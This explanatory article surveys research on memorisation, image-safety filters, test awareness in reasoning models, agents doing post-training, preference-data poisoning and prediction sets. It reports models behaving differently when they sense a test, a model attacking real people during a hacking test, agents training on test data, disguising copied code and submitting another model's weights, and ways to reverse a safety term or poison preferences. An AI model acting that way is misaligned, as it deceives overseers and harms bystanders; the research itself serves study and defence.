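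Some of the comparisons are uneven. The best open model averaged 90.3 per cent across four classification tasks and the best closed one, Claude 2.1, averaged 84.5 per cent, but the open model had a privacy budget (ε) of 8 and Claude a much stricter one, below 0.3. At ε = 0.1, an open model still beat GPT-3 Babbage, a weaker closed model than Claude, on three of the four tasks. All these models are now old, so the accuracy figures are little help in choosing one today. The finding about who receives the data is less dated, because it depends on where the model runs. But Hanke and colleagues based their costs for open models on rented cloud hardware, and a hospital that rents it has to trust the cloud company instead.

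The guarantee covers only the records that the hospital adds. It does not apply to anything the model had already retained from the web.

### Memorised or merely predictable?

A model memorises a training example when it stores it in a way that lets someone reproduce or detect it. The usual test is to give a language model the beginning of a training text and see whether it recites the rest. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, object that a model can also recite text it has never encountered. For example, it can count from 1 to 1,000 because it has learned to count. The team, which included Gummadi, was mostly from MPI-SWS.

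They propose comparing two training runs, one with the text and one without it. In each they measure the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the text. If L₀ is the lowest loss that the model ever reaches without training on the text, and L is its loss when it does train on it, then

contextual memorisation = (L₀ − L) / L₀

as soon as L is below L₀, and zero before that. Suppose a model that trained on a patient's address has a loss of 0.2 on it, and would have had 0.8 otherwise. The score is 0.75. A list of consecutive numbers might also have a loss of 0.2, but if the model would have predicted it equally well without training on it, the score is zero.

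Retraining a model for every text takes a lot of computation, so the team worked mainly with artificial languages whose grammar they wrote themselves. By the time a model was best at predicting new strings, it had already memorised some of its training strings. They conclude that a model cannot learn a language well without some memorisation. They could reduce it by temporarily leaving the strings the model already predicted best out of training. When they used this method to train a model from scratch on ordinary web text, its performance became more even but slightly worse on average.

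Ghosh and colleagues also re-examined 10,000 texts that earlier researchers had counted as memorised by Pythia-1B, a small open model. OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different collection, recited 52 per cent of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They infer that recitation tests overstate the privacy risk. Many of the texts are trivial, such as long runs of consecutive dates. The researchers found no sensitive personal data in the examples they inspected, although one is a copyright notice with a programmer's name and e-mail address.

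The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. By the paper's own criterion, a text counts as predictable only if OLMo recites it at least as accurately as Pythia, and just 39 per cent of the texts met it. Different training collections can also contain the same text. Both models perfectly recited a checksum, a long string of random-looking characters that web developers copy into their pages. A model could not work out that string from its knowledge of language, so both had almost certainly memorised it.

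The contextual measure can also be too lenient for protecting privacy. An attacker may be able to infer membership as soon as training on a text changes the loss at all, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that this happens no later than contextual memorisation begins. Unusual texts seem to be the most exposed, and a medical record is more like these than like a Bible verse. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 models in which presence in the training data mattered most for texts such as tables, passages in capitals and mixtures of languages.

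### Where is a memorised picture?

Image generators also memorise some of their training data. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture remains. Different noise should lead to a different picture, but for some captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces the original picture almost pixel for pixel every time.

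In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) at TU Darmstadt and CISPA looked for the neurons, the small computing units in a network, responsible for the copying. Their method, NeMo, finds neurons that react unusually strongly to a caption and switches them off until the copying stops. It then switches them back on one at a time to see which ones mattered. For exact copies, the median was four neurons, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Two neurons accounted for 17 per cent of the exactly copied pictures. Switching off even hundreds of such neurons hardly affected the quality of other pictures, so a developer could apparently delete a copyrighted photograph by switching off a few neurons.

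A year later, largely the same researchers disputed this in *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025). The model converts a caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before drawing anything. The researchers adjusted these numbers directly, in 50 small steps, to bring the output closer to the memorised picture. With the original captions, the untouched model had copied 98 per cent of the pictures, and NeMo had reduced this to 20 per cent. Adjusting the embeddings raised the share to 99 per cent after NeMo, and from zero to 72 per cent after Wanda, another method of removing parts of the network. The same 50 steps produced almost no copies of pictures that the model had not memorised.

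Kowalczuk and colleagues then started from a hundred random embeddings, and all of them led to the same memorised picture. The model's internal activity differed about as much between these embeddings as between captions for different pictures. Both removal methods also picked partly different parts of the network depending on the embedding. The researchers conclude that memorisation is spread through the model.

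The two papers disagree mainly about what the experiments mean. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already noted that the neurons they identified trigger the copying, while other parts of the model carry it out. NeMo probably finds the neurons that link the caption to the picture. Deactivating them stops people from retrieving the picture by typing the caption, but the picture stays in the model.

Whether that is good enough depends on the attacker. The search in *Finding Dori* steers towards the memorised picture, so whoever runs it must already have a copy. It proves that the model still contains the picture, which should matter to the photographer, but not that someone without a copy could extract it.

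To remove the pictures properly, Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained the whole model. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that still produced a copy and trained the model to produce a similar but different picture instead. After five rounds of training, adjusted embeddings recovered only 2 per cent of the memorised pictures, and general image quality had not suffered. A new attack might recover more, because the researchers tested the model with the same kind of search they had used in training. A developer also has to know which pictures the model has memorised. A public list exists for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but nobody has a comparable one for newer models, which train on cleaner data with fewer duplicates.

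### Steering away from harmful pictures

An image model that has trained on enough pornography can generate new pornographic pictures, sometimes without being asked to. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack, Kersting and colleagues at TU Darmstadt prompted Stable Diffusion with the word "body" and a country's name, for 50 countries. On average, 35 per cent of the pictures showed explicit nudity. For Japan the figure was over 75 per cent, which reflects the pictures found on the web under that search term.

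Their remedy intervenes at each step of generation. The model predicts the noise three times: without any text (n₀), with the user's prompt (n₁), and with a list of unsafe concepts such as hate, violence and nudity (n₂). Ordinary generation exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. Safe Latent Diffusion also subtracts the direction of the unsafe concepts:

n = n₀ + s × [(n₁ − n₀) − μ × (n₂ − n₀)]

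The factor s determines how closely the picture follows the prompt. The method calculates μ separately for every number in the prediction. μ is zero where the prompt does not lead towards the unsafe concepts, and at most one where it does. If the three predictions for one number are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and s is 2, ordinary generation gives 0.5, while the safe version with μ = 1 gives −0.1, so the picture moves the other way. Except at the strongest setting, the method leaves the first few steps alone to preserve the composition. It also uses momentum, which strengthens corrections that keep recurring.

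For the test, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts by real users that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures, and generated ten pictures for each. Automatic classifiers flagged 39 per cent of the pictures as inappropriate without the method, 19 per cent at the medium setting and 9 per cent at the strongest. The classifiers' false alarm rate was also about 9 per cent, so the test cannot show how many of the pictures still flagged were really harmful. Only 1.5 per cent of the prompts contained toxic language, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them.

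The method works only if the model has learned what violence or nudity looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing every such picture from the training data. This advice is slightly at odds with their finding that the method worked even better on a version of Stable Diffusion whose developers had filtered out sexual material.

### A filter with an adjustable policy

A separate filter can check pictures after generation, or clean up a training set beforehand. Most such filters use a fixed definition of what is unsafe, although a picture of cannabis may be acceptable in one country and not in another. *LlavaGuard*, also from Darmstadt, lets the operator write the policy. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built it from a model that handles both pictures and text.

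The filter receives a picture and a policy with nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, crime, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. The policy lists what is and isn't allowed in each category. The filter returns a rating (safe or unsafe), the category that fits best, and a short rationale that refers to the policy.

The team compiled 5,466 examples from an existing research collection and web searches, and kept 824 for testing. People assigned the categories and ratings, and a model wrote the rationales. To make the filter follow the policy, the researchers took pictures that people had labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit their category, and changed the label to safe.

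The table shows the results on the test examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe pictures and the share of unsafe pictures that a filter rated correctly. The policy score combines balanced accuracy with the share of correct answers under a rewritten policy.

| Filter | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe pictures found | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 90.8% | 91.4% | 89.9 |
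| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 88.7% | 86.7% | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 77.3 |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 27.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 66.9% | 45.2% | 60.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3% | 0.6% | 66.9 |

The policy score is misleading on its own. Llama Guard rated almost everything safe and still scored 66.9, because "safe" is the right answer to every example with a rewritten policy. LlavaGuard also had an advantage, because its training and test examples came from the same sources and followed the same labelling rules. In a check on pictures from other collections, people agreed with 88 per cent of LlavaGuard's ratings and 81 per cent of its rationales.

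Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures that researchers have used for years to train classifiers. LlavaGuard rated about 20,000 of them unsafe, including a picture of explicit nudity labelled "bath tub". The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the tool to collect unsafe pictures, or to suppress pictures of a marginalised group.

These methods help a company that runs an image generator on its own servers, where users cannot reach the filter. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete the filter, or delete Safe Latent Diffusion's safety term just as easily, or reverse the term's sign to get more harmful pictures. Stable Diffusion came with its own safety filter, but Schramowski and colleagues found that a popular website was generating pictures that this filter would have withheld.

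Differentially private training and the retraining in *Finding Dori* are harder to undo because they change the model itself, and those changes remain in every copy. But the retraining used a list of known pictures, and nobody can draw up such a list for violence in general.

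## How can one tell whether a model is aligned, and do people decide better with AI?

Unlike a picture filter, which gives a picture the same rating whoever submits it, a language model may behave differently if it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call test awareness. It may refuse a harmful request in a test but carry out the same request for a customer. Benchmarks such as OS-Harm would then make the model look safer than it is. They could also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that treats a test as unreal may do things in it that it would refuse to do in ordinary use.

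Test awareness is clearest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned unprompted in this text that it might be in an alignment test. OpenAI's o3 developed similar reasoning during training that was meant only to make it more capable.

### Turning test awareness up and down

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how this affects a model's safety. Abdelnabi and Salem, both then at Microsoft, wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in a name or a web address. One pair asked for a post claiming that vaccines contain harmful substances. The first version mentioned a plausible health forum, and the second an address containing "mockplatform".

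Three open reasoning models answered the requests. An LLM judge then searched their reasoning for passages that suggested the request might be a test, such as a remark that the user might be checking the model's compliance, and for passages that dealt only with the task. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each passage and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier correctly labelled 93 to 95 per cent of passages from requests it had not trained on, depending on the model.

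Such a classifier amounts to a direction m in the space of activations: the further a passage's activations lie along m, the more the passage resembles talk of a test. Abdelnabi and Salem picked the 800 rows of the model's weights that were most closely aligned with m and changed each row w:

w ← w + α × m

A positive α makes the model write more about tests, and a negative α makes it write less. In the model QwQ, the positive edit increased the share of answers that mentioned a possible test from 18 to 58 per cent, and the negative edit reduced it to below 1 per cent. The edits had similar effects on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that was not used to train the classifier.

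To measure compliance, the researchers used another 150 pairs of requests to do something harmful with a tool. A typical pair consisted of requests to forge an academic transcript, one from Stanford and the other from "Test University". The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model called the tool.

| Model | Name in the request | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
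|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | real | 36 | 29 | 56 |
| QwQ | invented | 70 | 53 | 85 |
| Qwen3 | real | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen3 | invented | 38 | 68 | 42 |
| Distill-Qwen | real | 12 | 9 | 28 |
| Distill-Qwen | invented | 21 | 15 | 40 |

All three unedited models complied much more often when the institution named in the request was invented. Reducing test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen somewhat safer, but it doubled Qwen3's compliance with requests that named a real institution. A safety test that the model recognises would therefore make Qwen3 look safer than it is and QwQ look less safe, so a tester can't apply the same correction to both.

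The result for Qwen3 is more worrying but less certain. Abdelnabi and Salem allowed the edit that reduced test awareness to be up to five times as strong as the one that increased it. Both edits raised Qwen3's compliance, so they may have weakened its refusals in some way unrelated to test awareness. The researchers also saw no significant change in compliance on HarmBench or on their first set of requests. They suspect their judge was poor at recognising partial refusals.

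In February 2026 Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping won a British government grant to take this further. It funds five full-time researchers for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). The grant comes through the Alignment Project, a programme of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government. The team plans to publish benchmarks, methods for finding test awareness inside a model, tools for reducing it, and recipes for "model organisms". These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it.

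Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment Group in Tübingen has already released one result on this subject, EvalAwareBench, a collection of about 103,000 entries. The group does not say whether the British grant paid for it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) has since used the benchmark and reprints the instructions for its LLM judge, which repeat much of Abdelnabi and Salem's wording. The judge must go by the meaning of the reasoning, not by keywords, and identify what type of test the model thought it was in.

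Test awareness has increased in Anthropic's recent models. When the company audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model's internal state appeared to represent the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for three of its other recent models was 32 to 36 per cent.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, forum user cheema (2026) discusses these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because Abdelnabi and Salem found opposite effects in two models from the same developer. A high rate of awareness alone therefore doesn't show whether the test results are too good or too bad.

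During a hacking test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, while its reasoning treated them as fictional. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's reasoning frequently described the people as simulated and gave invalid grounds for this. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the people were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and the researchers advise testers to take such behaviour seriously even when the reasoning mentions a simulation.

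### Agents that train other models

Developers increasingly use agents for AI research, including the training meant to make the next model safe. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Andriushchenko's group and others, tested how well agents do one part of this work, post-training. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

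Each agent received a small base model, one benchmark, a single powerful graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It had to find its own data and write its own training program. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing a correctly formed command for another program), creative writing and health advice. The agents were not allowed to train on the test questions, submit a different model or tamper with the test program. An LLM judge checked the agents' code, and flagged runs received the untrained model's score.

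In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to program. Its first attempt, with 203,000 training examples, ran out of time. It then cut the set to 20,000, fixed a problem caused by a missing file, trained again with 30,000 and raised the model's score from zero to 37 per cent, all in a little over nine hours.

The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 for the untrained base models and 51.1 for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about half a year earlier, had managed 9.9. Progress was fast, but the untrained models scored 18.1 per cent when the researchers simply put a few worked examples in the prompt. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own post-training had gained least, and with those weights Opus 4.6's entire lead over 18.1 comes from function calling. On the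 other six benchmarks together, the models scored slightly lower after ten hours of training than with a few examples in the prompt.

Agents did beat the developers in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's version scored 67. Google had built a general-purpose assistant, whereas the agent was training the model for a single test. The same agent also repeatedly trained on the function-calling test data, which the publisher had labelled "train". The 89 per cent score should come from a run that the judge had passed, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

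That mislabelled file could also have misled a careful human. Other violations are harder to excuse. An Opus 4.6 script contained two test questions with their answers, labelled in a comment as exact copies. In another case the agent renamed copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think that by then the rule was no longer in the text the model could read. If so, repeating the rule might have prevented the violation.

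The judge flagged Opus 4.6 most often, in 12 of 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their figures support this only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no violations. The agents generally knew the rule against training on test data and often restated it, but this did not always stop them from breaking it.

These scores date from early 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes later systems that have raised performance by giving agents a more structured way of working. One of them, AutoTrainess, provides separate procedures for planning, preparing data, training and testing. RSI-Dojo produces practice tasks so that developers can train the skill into the model instead of building it into the surrounding software. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) was using PostTrainBench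 to compare much newer agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Breaking a benchmark's rules does little damage in itself, but in July 2026 an OpenAI model exploited a weakness in its test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also acted inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 23 July, Andriushchenko gave a statement on the case to Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comment. His group had already argued in March, based on results from PostTrainBench, that capable agents need careful sandboxing and that their rule-breaking would become harder to detect.

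### Learning from corrupted preferences

The agents in PostTrainBench almost never used human preferences, although companies rely on them to teach a model how to behave. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. From many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

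P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

At MPI-SWS, Goran Radanovic and Adish Singla study what happens when some of the comparisons are wrong because people were careless or an attacker supplied them. Suppose 100 people compare an answer that admits ignorance with a confident guess, and 70 prefer the admission. The formula puts the admission ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If an attacker reverses 25 of those 70 judgements, the count becomes 45 to 55 and the difference falls to −0.20, so the developer unknowingly trains the model to bluff. Reversing 21 would be enough to put the guess ahead. If 95 people had preferred the admission, the attacker would have needed to reverse 46, so questions on which nearly everyone agrees are much harder to corrupt.

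Radanovic, Singla and their co-authors proposed a defence in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024). Their learner keeps every set of scores that is compatible with the data, given that somebody may have corrupted up to a fraction ε of the comparisons. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case score across these sets. They prove that the result is close to the best possible behaviour when ε is small and there are enough data. When ε is large, this caution cannot make up for the missing information. For example, if 45 of the 100 judgements favour the admission and up to 25 of the 100 may be false, anywhere from 20 to 70 people may really prefer it.

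The proof assumes that human preferences follow the formula above, that the scores depend linearly on known features of the behaviour, and that the data cover the situations to which good behaviour would lead. These conditions are hard to check for a large language model. The guarantee also applies only when a minority of the comparisons are false. If most people sincerely prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance, their comparisons do not count as false, and the model will still learn to guess confidently.

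Much the same team studied the problem from the attacker's side in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025). Nika, Nöther and colleagues calculated limits on how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a particular behaviour, both for training with a reward model and for a newer method that learns from the comparisons directly. A developer who knows these limits can judge how much data from unknown contributors is too much, though again only as far as the assumptions hold.

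### Choosing from a short list

Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez's group at MPI-SWS studies how a fallible model can help a person make decisions. Most such systems recommend a single answer, and the person has to work out when to trust it. People are often bad at this, and may accept wrong recommendations and overrule correct ones. The group's systems instead give the person a prediction set, a short list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

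To build such lists with 90 per cent coverage for pictures, the developer needs a classifier and calibration cases, which are pictures with known answers that the classifier did not train on. With 99 calibration cases, the developer scores each one by subtracting the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer from 1, so a high score means a large error. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold. In general, for n cases and a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

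The reason is that, if the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the list contains every answer to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a blurred picture with 0.45 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat", 0.16 for "bear" and very little for anything else, the person would see those three answers. The method works even with a poor classifier, although the lists will be long. The 90 per cent is an average over many pictures, so the lists may contain the right answer much less often for one difficult kind of picture.

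The person must then choose from the list, even if another answer seems better. The share of correct decisions is therefore the share of lists that contain the right answer (the coverage), multiplied by the share of those lists from which the person picks it. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time alone. If coverage is 90 per cent and the person picks correctly from 90 per cent of the short lists that contain the right answer, 81 per cent of decisions are correct. Raising coverage to 99 per cent makes the lists longer, and if the person then picks correctly from only 75 per cent of them, the share of correct decisions falls to 74 per cent. The highest coverage is not necessarily the best, so the developer has to test different settings with people.

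*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) tested a system that gives people a list of possible answers, with 2,751 participants who classified pictures. To find the best setting for the system faster, the researchers assumed that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it. One decision then gives information about several settings. Participants who had to choose from the list did better than those who could ignore it, which fits the idea that people do not know when to overrule a model.

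A strict list also leads some people who would have been right on their own to get the answer wrong, because the list omits the right one. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez showed how to keep the frequency of such cases below a chosen limit, again under assumptions about how people choose, and found that a lower limit reduces accuracy somewhat. A hospital might accept lower average accuracy so that fewer doctors are kept from a diagnosis they would have gotten right.

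In 2025 the group extended the idea to decisions that affect later ones. For *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 participants play a wildfire-fighting game. At each step, an AI agent narrowed down the possible actions and the participant chose among those left. Players with this support did about 30 per cent better than players without it, and just over 2 per cent better than the agent alone. Most of the benefit to the players therefore came from the agent. The 2 per cent gain matters for keeping a person involved, because without it an operator interested only in the score could let the agent play alone.

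Capable agents would be harder to supervise in this way. A fire game has a limited number of moves and a score at the end, whereas an agent in PostTrainBench can write any program, and a supervisor may need hours to find out that a data set contains test questions. Calibration would require dozens of comparable cases in which somebody already knows the right action. Coverage of 90 per cent is also far too low where one wrong action can delete a company's records.

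Test awareness creates a problem that the picture studies did not have. The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to come from the same source, and they do not if the model behaves differently in tests. The model would also draw up the list of actions, so a misaligned model could leave out the safe one, and a supervisor who had to choose from the list could not select it.
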